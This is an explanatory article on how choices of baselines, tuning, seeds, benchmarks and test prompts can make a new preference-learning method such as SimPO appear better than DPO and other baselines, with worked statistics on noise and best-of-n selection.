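# How benchmark and task selection can favour a proposed training method over its baselines in preference-learning papers

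## What a preference-learning paper compares and which choices its authors make

Preference learning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or another AI model mark the better response in each pair, and adjust the model to favour responses like the better ones. Researchers have proposed many ways of making that adjustment. A paper that proposes one nearly always includes a table in which the new method beats its baselines, the existing methods that the authors chose for comparison. How much readers can learn about the method from such a table depends on what the authors decided before and while they filled it in.

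### The training pipeline

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard preference-learning process, which starts with a model that can only continue text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train this model to imitate good responses, so that it answers a question instead of, for example, adding more questions. The SFT model then writes two responses to each of many prompts, and annotators pick the better one. A prompt with its two responses and the annotator's choice is called a preference pair.

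The older of two approaches from here is to train a separate reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimisation), adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Reward models are reliable only on text similar to what they were trained on, so developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is a setting β (beta) times the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model itself. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference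 Optimization*, count four models in memory at once for this approach and two for the newer one.

The newer way is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and it comes out of a piece of algebra. For the objective just described (high reward, minus β times the KL divergence), the best possible model has a known formula: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that everything adds up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. The awkward rescaling term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of the other. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to minimise, that needs no reward model:

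$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred ("winning") response and y_l the rejected one. The quantity g(y) compares the probability of a response y under the model in training, π_θ, with its probability under the reference model, π_ref. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. Training is meant to widen the difference between g(y_w) and g(y_l), which β scales. The function σ converts the scaled difference into a probability between 0 and 1, the logarithm and minus sign turn a high probability into a low loss, and 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs.

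Each pair's influence on training has a weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model gets the pair right, and β sets how quickly it shrinks. Suppose that training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1 the weight has only dropped to about 0.47, but with β = 1 it is already down to 0.2. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on such training, adds that the loss can fall while the preferred response itself becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one drops faster, because only the gap between them counts.

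A DPO variant changes the loss, often by a single line of code. Four of them turn up again and again in comparison tables:

- IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), uses a squared error, so that the gap heads for a fixed target instead of growing without limit.
- KTO, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, does without pairs and needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each single response.
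- ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, adds a penalty for the rejected response to the ordinary SFT loss, which merges the two stages into one and removes the reference model.
- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also drops the reference model. It scores a response by its average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) and sets a margin, γ, by which the preferred response should win.

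### The usual tests

The table below describes the common tests, using Rafailov and colleagues' setup for TL;DR and the Anthropic data, and Meng and colleagues' setup for the rest.

| Test | Prompts | What the model has to do | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Held-out Reddit posts | Summarise the post | A human-written summary | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Held-out dialogues | Reply to a user | The reply that annotators preferred | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
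| AlpacaEval 2 | 805, from five datasets | Follow general instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw and length-controlled win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Solve well-defined technical problems | An early GPT-4 | Win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
| MT-Bench | 80, in eight categories | Converse on varied subjects | None | Rating from 1 to 10, GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | Reach the right number | None | Share of correct answers |

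A win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge model, here a version of GPT-4, picks the tested model's response over the opponent's. The length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's preference for longer responses. Most of these tests therefore use one AI model's verdicts as a proxy for what people would prefer. The exceptions are GSM8K and MATH, a similar collection of competition problems, whose answers are right or wrong and can be scored without judging style. The Anthropic data is used for both testing and training, but its 170,000 dialogues are mainly a source of preference pairs for training.

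The tests also differ in how clearly they separate methods. Meng and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3, a freely available model, with nine methods. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, all nine trained models and the starting model scored between 6.7 and 7.0 on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2, the same models ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%. Meng and colleagues say the small MT-Bench differences may be due to chance. An author therefore has a reason to prefer AlpacaEval 2, whether the aim is to show a clear winner or to use an informative test.

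### How a results table comes together

SimPO makes a good worked example because its authors wrote down their decisions in more detail than most. Roughly in the order in which they come up, these were:

- The starting model. They used Llama 3 and Mistral, both with seven or eight billion parameters, each in a raw version that they put through SFT themselves and in a ready-made chat version. That makes four set-ups. The headline figure in the abstract, a 72.4% length-controlled win rate, belongs to yet another model, Gemma 2.
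- The training data. All four set-ups drew on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For the chat versions, the starting model wrote five new responses to each prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and the worst of them as the pair. A stronger ranking model gave much better results, and the Gemma 2 run used that one.
- The baselines. There were eight, all of which learn from a fixed dataset. The authors left a comparison with PPO to future work.
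- The tuning. Every method got its own search over learning rates (the size of each training step) and over whatever settings its loss contains. Baselines with too little tuning can lose for that reason alone.
- The tasks and prompts. Three chat benchmarks went into the main table.
- The randomness of the responses. A setting called temperature controls it, and its value on AlpacaEval 2 varied between set-ups. For the raw Llama 3 the authors searched for a good value using DPO and then kept it for every method, which if anything helped DPO.
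- The judge and the metric. On the chat version of Mistral a baseline called CPO beats DPO by raw win rate (28.8% against 24.9%) and loses to it by length-controlled win rate (23.8% against 26.8%).
- The number of runs. Each cell of the main table holds one figure. An appendix adds error ranges for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, of a kind that these benchmarks normally compute across prompts. Such ranges leave out what would happen if one trained the model again with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run.
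- The place of each result: abstract, main table or appendix.

Whether a result appears in the main table or an appendix can affect which method readers think is better. In the raw Llama 3 set-up, the main table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 22.0% for SimPO, 18.2% for DPO and 12.2% for ORPO. An appendix shows the reverse order on GSM8K, where ORPO solves 50.0% of the problems, DPO 38.7% and SimPO 31.5%. The starting model solved 46.3% before any preference training. Meng and colleagues discuss the drop in mathematics under the paper's limitations and offer several possible causes, but someone who reads only the abstract will learn only the AlpacaEval 2 ranking.

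### Researcher degrees of freedom

Open decisions of this kind are called researcher degrees of freedom. *Conclusion Stability for Natural Language Based Mining of Design Discussions* (2021), a software-engineering study, defines them as the multiple, equally probable paths of analysis in any study, any of which might lead to a significant result. Ten decisions with two defensible options each already allow 1,024 different results tables, and a method that is no better than its baselines will score higher than them in many of those tables.

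Authors get favourable results through ordinary development work, not by computing all 1,024 and printing the best. A team has spent months on a method, and a paper with a clear win is easier to publish than one without. If the new method does badly on a test, the team looks for a bug or a poor learning rate and often finds one. Nobody investigates when a baseline does badly, because everyone expected it to. The team stops work once the table looks convincing. Each step is reasonable on its own, and most are good engineering, but the team has only checked the results that went against its method.

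The ORPO paper seems to contain an example of uneven troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 with SFT followed by DPO as a baseline, but could not evaluate the resulting model's outputs at all. They took this as support for ORPO. A bad setting could just as well have caused the failure, and other developers had already built good models from Llama 2 with DPO, such as Tülu 2 in late 2023. If ORPO had produced the unusable outputs, Hong and colleagues would surely have kept looking for the cause.

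Habits shared across a field also favour the proposed method. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) describes how weak baselines spread when researchers reuse an earlier experimental design without questioning it. It also covers "HARKing", which means forming a hypothesis after seeing the results and presenting it as the one being tested. A mild case in preference learning could be deciding, after seeing the scores, that the method had always been meant for chat and not for mathematics. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) showed in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* that common ways of summarising the results of many algorithms over many datasets can be manipulated, intentionally or inadvertently.

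Not every choice favours the authors. Rafailov and colleagues put extra tuning into PPO for one of their experiments and barely tuned β for their own method. The pressure on authors tends to favour their method, but how much it adds to a typical win has to be measured.

### Three claims in one table

"Our method outperforms DPO" can mean that the method scored higher than DPO in the paper's tests, with the settings used, that it is better in general, or that it is better because of the mechanism the paper describes. Papers switch between these meanings, often within one abstract, though each needs its own evidence.

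A results table directly supports only a narrow claim about the tests it reports. Some authors claim no more than that. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues said that IPO did better than DPO "on some illustrative examples". Their caution was wise, because when Meng and colleagues later ran both, IPO trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from one to thirty billion parameters, but still concluded that no single loss of its kind is best everywhere.

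Later papers tend to repeat a result without its qualifications. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another loss, says KTO "has been shown to match or exceed" the performance of methods like DPO, but doesn't mention tests or models. In the SimPO table, KTO is behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in every set-up, though on GSM8K with the raw Mistral it is far ahead, 38.5% to 21.8%. SimPO's own win is also repeated without its qualifications. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the field, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) ask "Why does SimPO outperform DPO despite apparent simplicity?", which treats a finding about four set-ups as a general fact to be explained.

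A claim about mechanism needs an experiment that isolates the mechanism, usually an ablation, in which the authors remove one component and test again. On the raw Mistral, removing the averaging over tokens lowers SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, well below DPO's 15.1%. This shows that the averaging matters, but why it matters is harder to establish. Meng and colleagues argue mainly that averaging makes the training reward match the quantity that guides the model when it writes. They also report that the model without averaging produces long, repetitive text, and the ablation fits equally well with the simpler explanation that averaging keeps responses from getting too long.

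The smallest experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* is probably the best test of a mechanism among these papers. Rafailov and colleagues argued that DPO pursues the same objective as PPO, only more efficiently. To check this, they had a small model complete film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, which let them measure reward and KL divergence exactly, without a judge model. Over 22 training runs across the methods, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against a PPO that had access to the true reward. This result supports the stated mechanism more directly than any win rate could, but only for one task, one small model and the PPO implementations available to them.

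## How picking the best of several noisy results creates an apparent gain

Every score in a results table depends partly on luck. If Meng and colleagues had used 805 other prompts for AlpacaEval 2, or had trained their models again with a different seed, each win rate would have been a little higher or lower. This luck favours no method if each gets one try, but it favours the new method when researchers try it many times, try the baseline once or twice, and report the best result of each.

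### Noise from the test

A benchmark's prompts stand in for all the requests that users might make. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool and applies the usual formula for a sampled proportion. When a model wins a share p of n prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the win rate over the whole pool from which the prompts were drawn. For a 40% win rate on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, it is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 805) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from 36.6% to 43.4%.

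The errors that papers report for AlpacaEval 2 are about this size or slightly smaller, because the judge can award a fraction of a win. In one set-up of *ConfPO* (2025), which proposes another DPO variant, the new method beats SimPO by 38.4% to 37.3% on the raw win rate. Each figure has an error of 1.7 points, so the lead could easily be luck. SimPO's lead over DPO on the raw Mistral, however, is too large for the draw of prompts to plausibly explain. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) reprints those results as 20.8% against 12.5%, with errors of 1.2 and 1.0 points.

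To compare two models, one needs the error of the difference between them. If each model had faced its own set of prompts, the squares of the errors would add up, and two errors of 1.7 points would make √(1.7² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.4. But both models answer the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for nearly every model and some are hard, so a draw with many easy ones lifts both scores, and this shared luck disappears when one score is subtracted from the other:

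$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The last term, the covariance, is large when two models tend to succeed on the same prompts. If their results on each prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops from 2.4 points to 1.7. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when both models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference is about as large as that of one score. By this rule, two models near 40% on AlpacaEval 2 must be about 3.4 points apart to pass a 5% significance test. Wang only studied tests with right and wrong answers, so applying the rule to win rates is a reasonable guess.

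Some of the noise comes from the models, which choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang found that this randomness usually adds more noise to a comparison than the draw of questions does. Averaging the scores over several answers to each question reduces the noise from the models' randomness, but not the noise from the draw of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models need to be 11 points apart to be distinguishable from noise if one ignores the pairing and takes one answer per problem. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

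Scores on very small tests can be almost useless unless they are averaged over several runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on two mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 problems, changing only the random seed used to generate the answers. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. They then retested several models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The reported gains for one family, Open-RS, were 10–15%. Averaged over ten runs on the 30-problem test, its three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. Only one of the retested models, DeepScaleR, was clearly better than the starting model across the benchmarks. Noise may not be the whole explanation, since the original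 papers also used different evaluation software and settings.

### Noise from training

Error bars calculated across prompts apply to a model that has already been trained. They don't include the variation from training again with a new seed, which changes the order of the data and produces a slightly different model. Wang points out that repeated training runs tested on the same questions don't measure how much the results depend on the choice of questions.

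Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, blamed their training data, and built five more datasets before they measured this noise. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had been trying to interpret. They calculated that they would need about 11 training runs per version for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Three runs are too few to estimate the noise precisely, and with two scores almost equal and one far below, it looks more like an occasional failed run than an even scatter. The experiments also used SFT, not preference training.

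*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports how much scores vary between runs of the same preference-training method. On GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three seeds per method, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for IPO, 0.6 for DPO and 1.8 for both KTO and SimPO. With a model twice that size, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

Li nearly missed this noise because the training software did not pass the seed to the component that orders the data. Runs with different seeds were therefore identical, and the smaller model scored exactly 51.18% with DPO three times. After Li fixed the bug, three runs with different data orders averaged 49.08%. An honest report of the first result as "three seeds, no variation" would have greatly overstated its precision.

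Seed noise is often small enough for a real gain to stand out. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, both for DPO and for a new method that leads it by 3.9 to 4.6 points. Comparing methods on the same seeds also helps. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) does this for two reinforcement-learning methods on three seeds, and the new one leads by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. Although these leads are similar, the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from 1.6 to 4.7 points because there are only three pairs.

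In other papers, the difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. *QLPO* (2026) reports an accuracy of 69.0% for its method and 68.7% for the baseline, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5 points between seeds. *QLPO* acknowledges this and bases its case on shorter responses instead. A noise figure from one paper is also not a reliable guide to the noise in another. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models by five routes with three seeds each, and the typical standard deviation of one score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the route.

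### The best of several tries

Suppose two methods are equally good and each result has a random error with standard deviation σ. The better result is above the average of the two by half the gap between them. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that gap averages 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the better result overstates the method's true quality by about 0.56σ on average.

For n results, the expected excess of the highest one is

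$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ(x) is the normal curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The factor n is there because any of the n results can be the highest, and the power n − 1 is there because the other n − 1 results must all lie below it. The last column of the table assumes an error of 1.5 points.

| Number of tries | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Expected excess, in points |
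|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 2.9 |

The first few tries add the most. It takes 100 of them to reach 2.5 standard deviations.

If researchers report the best of 24 settings for their own method but run the baseline once, their method will appear to win by 2.9 points on average even though it is no better. If they report the best of five settings for the baseline, its score is too high by 1.7 points and the false gain shrinks to 1.2. With 24 settings each, both scores are too high by the same amount on average, so neither method has an advantage.

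Searches on this scale are normal; the ranges that Meng and colleagues list for SimPO allow 48 combinations. The apparent gain arises if authors choose the winner by its score on the same test they report, and this seems to happen. In *AlphaPO*, which builds on SimPO, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) write that researchers tune SimPO's settings on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 and choose the final model by its win rate. The usual standard error does not account for this selection, because it is calculated as if the best run were the only one.

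This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but settings tested on the same prompts share some of their error, and the shared part cannot help one setting beat another. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 2.9 points to 2.1.

The other assumption is that all 24 settings are equally good. In practice some learning rates are much better than others, so a search finds real improvement as well as luck. Suppose true quality also varies between settings, with standard deviation τ. The best observed score is then on average 1.95 × √(σ² + τ²) above the average setting. Luck accounts for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that gain, which shrinks as the settings differ more. If σ and τ are both 1.5 points, the best of 24 scores 4.1 points above average, and half of that is luck. If τ is 3 points instead, it scores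 6.5 points above average, and only 1.3 of those are luck. Even the real improvement may be weak evidence for the new method, because the baseline might have improved just as much in a search of the same length.

Testing the chosen model on fresh prompts removes some of the false gain. Take the 24 equally good settings again, and suppose that 1.2 points of the 1.5-point error come from the prompts and the random answers, and 0.9 from the training seed. (Their squares, 1.44 and 0.81, add up to 1.5².) The false gain of 2.9 points divides in proportion to these squares, 64% to 36%, so fresh prompts would remove about 1.9 points. About one point would remain, because the chosen model really did turn out better than the method's usual result. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use this particular model, but finding out whether the method is better requires training again at the chosen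 setting with new seeds. Neither fresh prompts nor new seeds will remove an advantage that the new method owes to a longer search for good settings.

### The best of several benchmarks

Authors can also pick among benchmarks, and the arithmetic is similar. Suppose that the new method and the baseline are equally good and the authors compare them on six independent tests. The new method will lead on at least one test 98% of the time, because the baseline leads on all six with a probability of only 0.5⁶. Requiring significance at the 5% level reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The chance of at least one significant difference, in one direction or the other, is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, and the chance of at least one significant win for the new method is 14%. If the measured difference on each test has a standard error of 1.7 points, the new method's largest lead will average 2.2 points.

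Real benchmark results are not independent, because they come from the same trained model. A lucky seed can raise its scores on every benchmark, and chat benchmarks with similar judges reward similar responses. This makes an isolated win less likely than the calculation suggests, but a win on all of the benchmarks more likely. On six independent tests, a method that is no better than its baseline would lead on all of them 1.6% of the time. If the six tests measured the same thing with the same random error, it would do so half the time. First place on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench together is therefore weaker evidence than three independent wins would be.

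The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons (giving about 0.8% for each of six tests). Li applied it to 20 DPO variants. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not significant after correction. A correction only works if the number of comparisons includes those that researchers ran but left out of the paper.

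### Whether new methods keep their lead

Papers rarely report how many runs came before the published one, so it is hard to calculate how much selection has inflated a given result. One can instead check whether a method's published lead persists when people with no stake in it repeat the comparison. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues did this in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (2021). They studied software that cleans up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA, a field with many repeated comparisons.

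They found 27 relevant papers and looked for pairs of methods that appeared together both in the paper that introduced the newer method and in at least one later paper by authors who had developed neither. The later paper could be a comparison study or could introduce a third method. Meng and colleagues, for example, tested IPO against DPO without having developed either. Because both papers include the same two methods, a newer method that really is better should also win in the later paper.

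In the introducing papers, the newer method came out ahead for 18 of 19 pairs, or 94.7%. In the neutral comparisons, it came out ahead 64.3% of the time (49.5 of 77, with a tie counted as half). Two equally good methods would give 50%, so the newer methods probably were somewhat better on average, but they won far less often than in the introducing papers. Buchka and colleagues also counted each separate experiment within the papers, which brought the number of pairs to 28. The newer method won 83.2% of the experiments in introducing papers and 61.2% of those in neutral ones. The introducing papers thus included some experiments that the newer method lost, but it still came out ahead overall in almost every case.

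Buchka and colleagues call the study illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically, the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral, and they recorded only which method won, not by how much. Many of the comparisons also overlap, which ruled out confidence intervals. The study cannot separate the effect of lucky selection from the effects of uneven tuning or a favourable choice of data. Part of the drop could also come from the neutral papers, because authors introducing a third method have little reason to tune either of the two older ones. If the newer of those two needs careful settings, it would then lose some of its real lead.

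## How the choice of tasks and test prompts can decide the winner

Averaging over many prompts and seeds reduces the effect of luck on a comparison, but the choice of tests can still determine which method wins. If one method really is better at chat and another at mathematics, the winner depends on which ability the authors test. Authors can exploit this by picking tests after seeing the scores. They can also favour a method unintentionally when they pick tests for ordinary reasons, such as cost, custom or the method's purpose.

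### The same models on different tasks

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, were the first to describe this problem fully for machine learning. They used many models' scores on well-known benchmarks to recompute the rankings with some tasks left out. SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, averages eight tasks, and they ranked more than 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four. Six different models came first on at least one set, and there were almost 60 different top-three lists. On VTAB, which has 19 image tasks, 12 of the 32 models came first on at least one task.

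These totals count wins by any margin, so some of the changes at the top are probably noise. They also don't show how often each model won, so one model could have come first on most of the 70 combinations. The choice of tasks mattered mainly among good models. In a closer look at ten designs, three never reached the top five on any of the task selections listed.

An author who searches for favourable datasets can change how methods rank much more. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) took 13 forecasting methods and looked for the datasets that made each one look best. With four datasets, a common number in that field, an author could present six of the 13 methods as the best and ten as among the top three. With three datasets, those numbers rise to seven and twelve.

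Hand-picking datasets can make even a worthless method beat its baseline. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) introduces a deliberately bad method that discards the first quarter of every data series before comparing it with others. It beat the baseline on all 20 datasets that its inventors had picked from a large public archive, although it was a bad idea on the archive as a whole. A reader who sees only the 20 results can't tell whether the authors chose the datasets before or after they knew the scores.

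A small selection of tasks is less misleading if it is chosen before anyone has looked at the results. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tested several selection methods that did not use the scores of the models being ranked. They compared the rankings on a few datasets with the ranking on the whole benchmark using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. A typical selection method needed five datasets to reach an average of 0.9 for time-series classification, five or six for text tasks and 15 for recommender systems. Reaching 0.9 reliably took 11 or 12 datasets in the first two fields, and even 20 were too few for recommender systems.

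A correlation of 0.9 also doesn't guarantee the right winner. If the first and third of nine models swap places, the correlation between the two rankings is still 0.93. Preference learning was not among the fields studied, but a main table with three benchmarks, like SimPO's, looks small by this standard.

### Several winners in one set of results

The same exercise is possible for preference learning because Meng and colleagues tested all nine of their methods on six standard tests as well as the three chat benchmarks in their main table. The six tests, reported in an appendix, are GSM8K, MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to). The table below takes different parts of the results for the raw Mistral set-up and gives the headline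 that each would support.

| Results shown | Scores | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard | SimPO 21.5% and 16.6%, DPO 15.1% and 10.4% | SimPO clearly beats DPO |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | SimPO 7.3, DPO 7.3 | SimPO is no better than DPO |
| TruthfulQA | KTO 56.6%, DPO 53.1%, SimPO 50.7% | SimPO is less truthful than DPO |
| GSM8K | ORPO 42.2%, starting model 28.1%, SimPO 22.2%, DPO 21.8% | ORPO improves mathematics, while SimPO and DPO damage it |
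| Average of the appendix's six tests | KTO 63.4%, ORPO 62.8%, SimPO 59.3%, DPO 59.2% | KTO is the best all-round method |

On the chat version of Mistral, CPO beats SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6% to 21.0%. Meng and colleagues point out that CPO's responses are about 50% longer and that Arena-Hard doesn't penalise length. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge, SimPO isn't first in any of the four set-ups. The average of the six appendix tests has a different winner in each set-up: KTO, DPO, ORPO and CPO.

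Some of these headlines are better supported than others. SimPO leads the best baseline on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.6 to 4.8 points in every set-up, but the MT-Bench gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. The TruthfulQA headline doesn't hold for Llama 3, where SimPO comes first in both set-ups. The results support a claim about chat, but even the paper's own main table doesn't support its statement that SimPO achieves "the best overall performance across all benchmarks and settings".

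To their credit, Meng and colleagues made this criticism possible by running every method on tests that did not favour their own and reporting all the scores. They also entered a model in Chatbot Arena, a website where users type in their own prompts and vote for the better of two responses, so they had no control over the prompts. After SimPO training, Gemma 2 rose from 36th to 25th place and became the highest-ranked model with fewer than ten billion parameters. This is good evidence that real users preferred the model after training. It is weaker evidence that SimPO is better than DPO, because the paper compares the trained model with the starting model and other developers' models, not with a DPO-trained Gemma 2.

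### Tests that resemble the training data

Authors often hold back part of a preference dataset for testing. This shows how well a method has learned from that dataset, but a method that does well on these prompts can still fail on others.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of general and safety data. They then scored each version on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and "proactivity", which means offering a helpful alternative when refusing a harmful request. A larger Llama model assigned most of the scores. They tested each version on held-out prompts from the training collections and on prompts from other collections. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version answered instead of refusing.

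| Training | Held-out prompts from the training collection | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

On DataAdvisor, which was not used in training, the KTO model answered 34.3% of the harmful requests and the PPO model answered 2.0%. A paper with only the first column of results could instead report that KTO is slightly safer than PPO. The judge is unlikely to explain the gap on DataAdvisor, since human annotators agreed with its safety verdicts 98.4% of the time. However, the study used one fairly old model and one group of settings per method, so the exact order of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

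Similarity to the training data may also explain some gains on tests that look independent. Most methods in the SimPO paper improved on ARC and HellaSwag, and Meng and colleagues suggest that the preference data may contain similar prompts.

### Tests that reward what the new loss targets

Each loss changes a model's behaviour differently, so the choice of which behaviour to test can favour one loss over another. Janiak and colleagues' DPO models tended to write long responses, which helped them on proactivity, because a long refusal has room to suggest useful alternatives, but hurt them on conciseness. PPO had the best balance of the two. An author could therefore make DPO look better by testing proactivity or worse by testing conciseness, and could defend either choice with good arguments.

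Scores for the same quality can depend on the test prompts. DPO and KTO scored poorly on conciseness for general instructions but very well for summaries of Reddit posts.

ORPO kept its mathematical ability, while most other methods lost some. Meng and colleagues think this is largely because ORPO's loss includes the ordinary SFT loss. Testing retained abilities favours such a method over one that pushes harder towards the preferred style, which would do better on a chat benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues describe a similar advantage for transformers in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Seven of its eight tasks involve judging how two pieces of text relate, which suits transformers because they can compare every word of one text with every word of the other.

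Comparisons on tasks that none of the methods' inventors chose are a useful check. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), which is about making models write like a particular user, includes a preliminary comparison of DPO with IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on two Amazon review-writing tasks. None of the four consistently beat DPO, and several were noticeably worse on measures of similarity to a reference text. The researchers only wanted a good method to build on, so they had no obvious reason to favour DPO or the alternatives.

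### Tests on which every method ties

A test on which all methods score about the same does not affect which one wins. If a new method ties with its baselines on four tests and beats them on a fifth, the authors can truthfully write that it "matches or exceeds" them on all five, even though only the fifth test showed a difference.

Methods can tie because a test is too easy, too hard or too small, or because preference training barely affects what it measures. On the raw Llama 3, all nine methods in the SimPO paper score between 64.0% and 65.0% on MMLU. Scores well above 65% are possible, but MMLU mostly measures knowledge that a model picked up before preference training.

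Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied ties among the best available models. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable, and stagnated if the models are indistinguishable at a lower level. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth model with the standard error of that gap:

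$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE of the gap}}$$

The saturation index S is 1 if the first- and fifth-ranked models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated. Keeping the test items secret made no measurable difference, although only four of the benchmarks had secret items.

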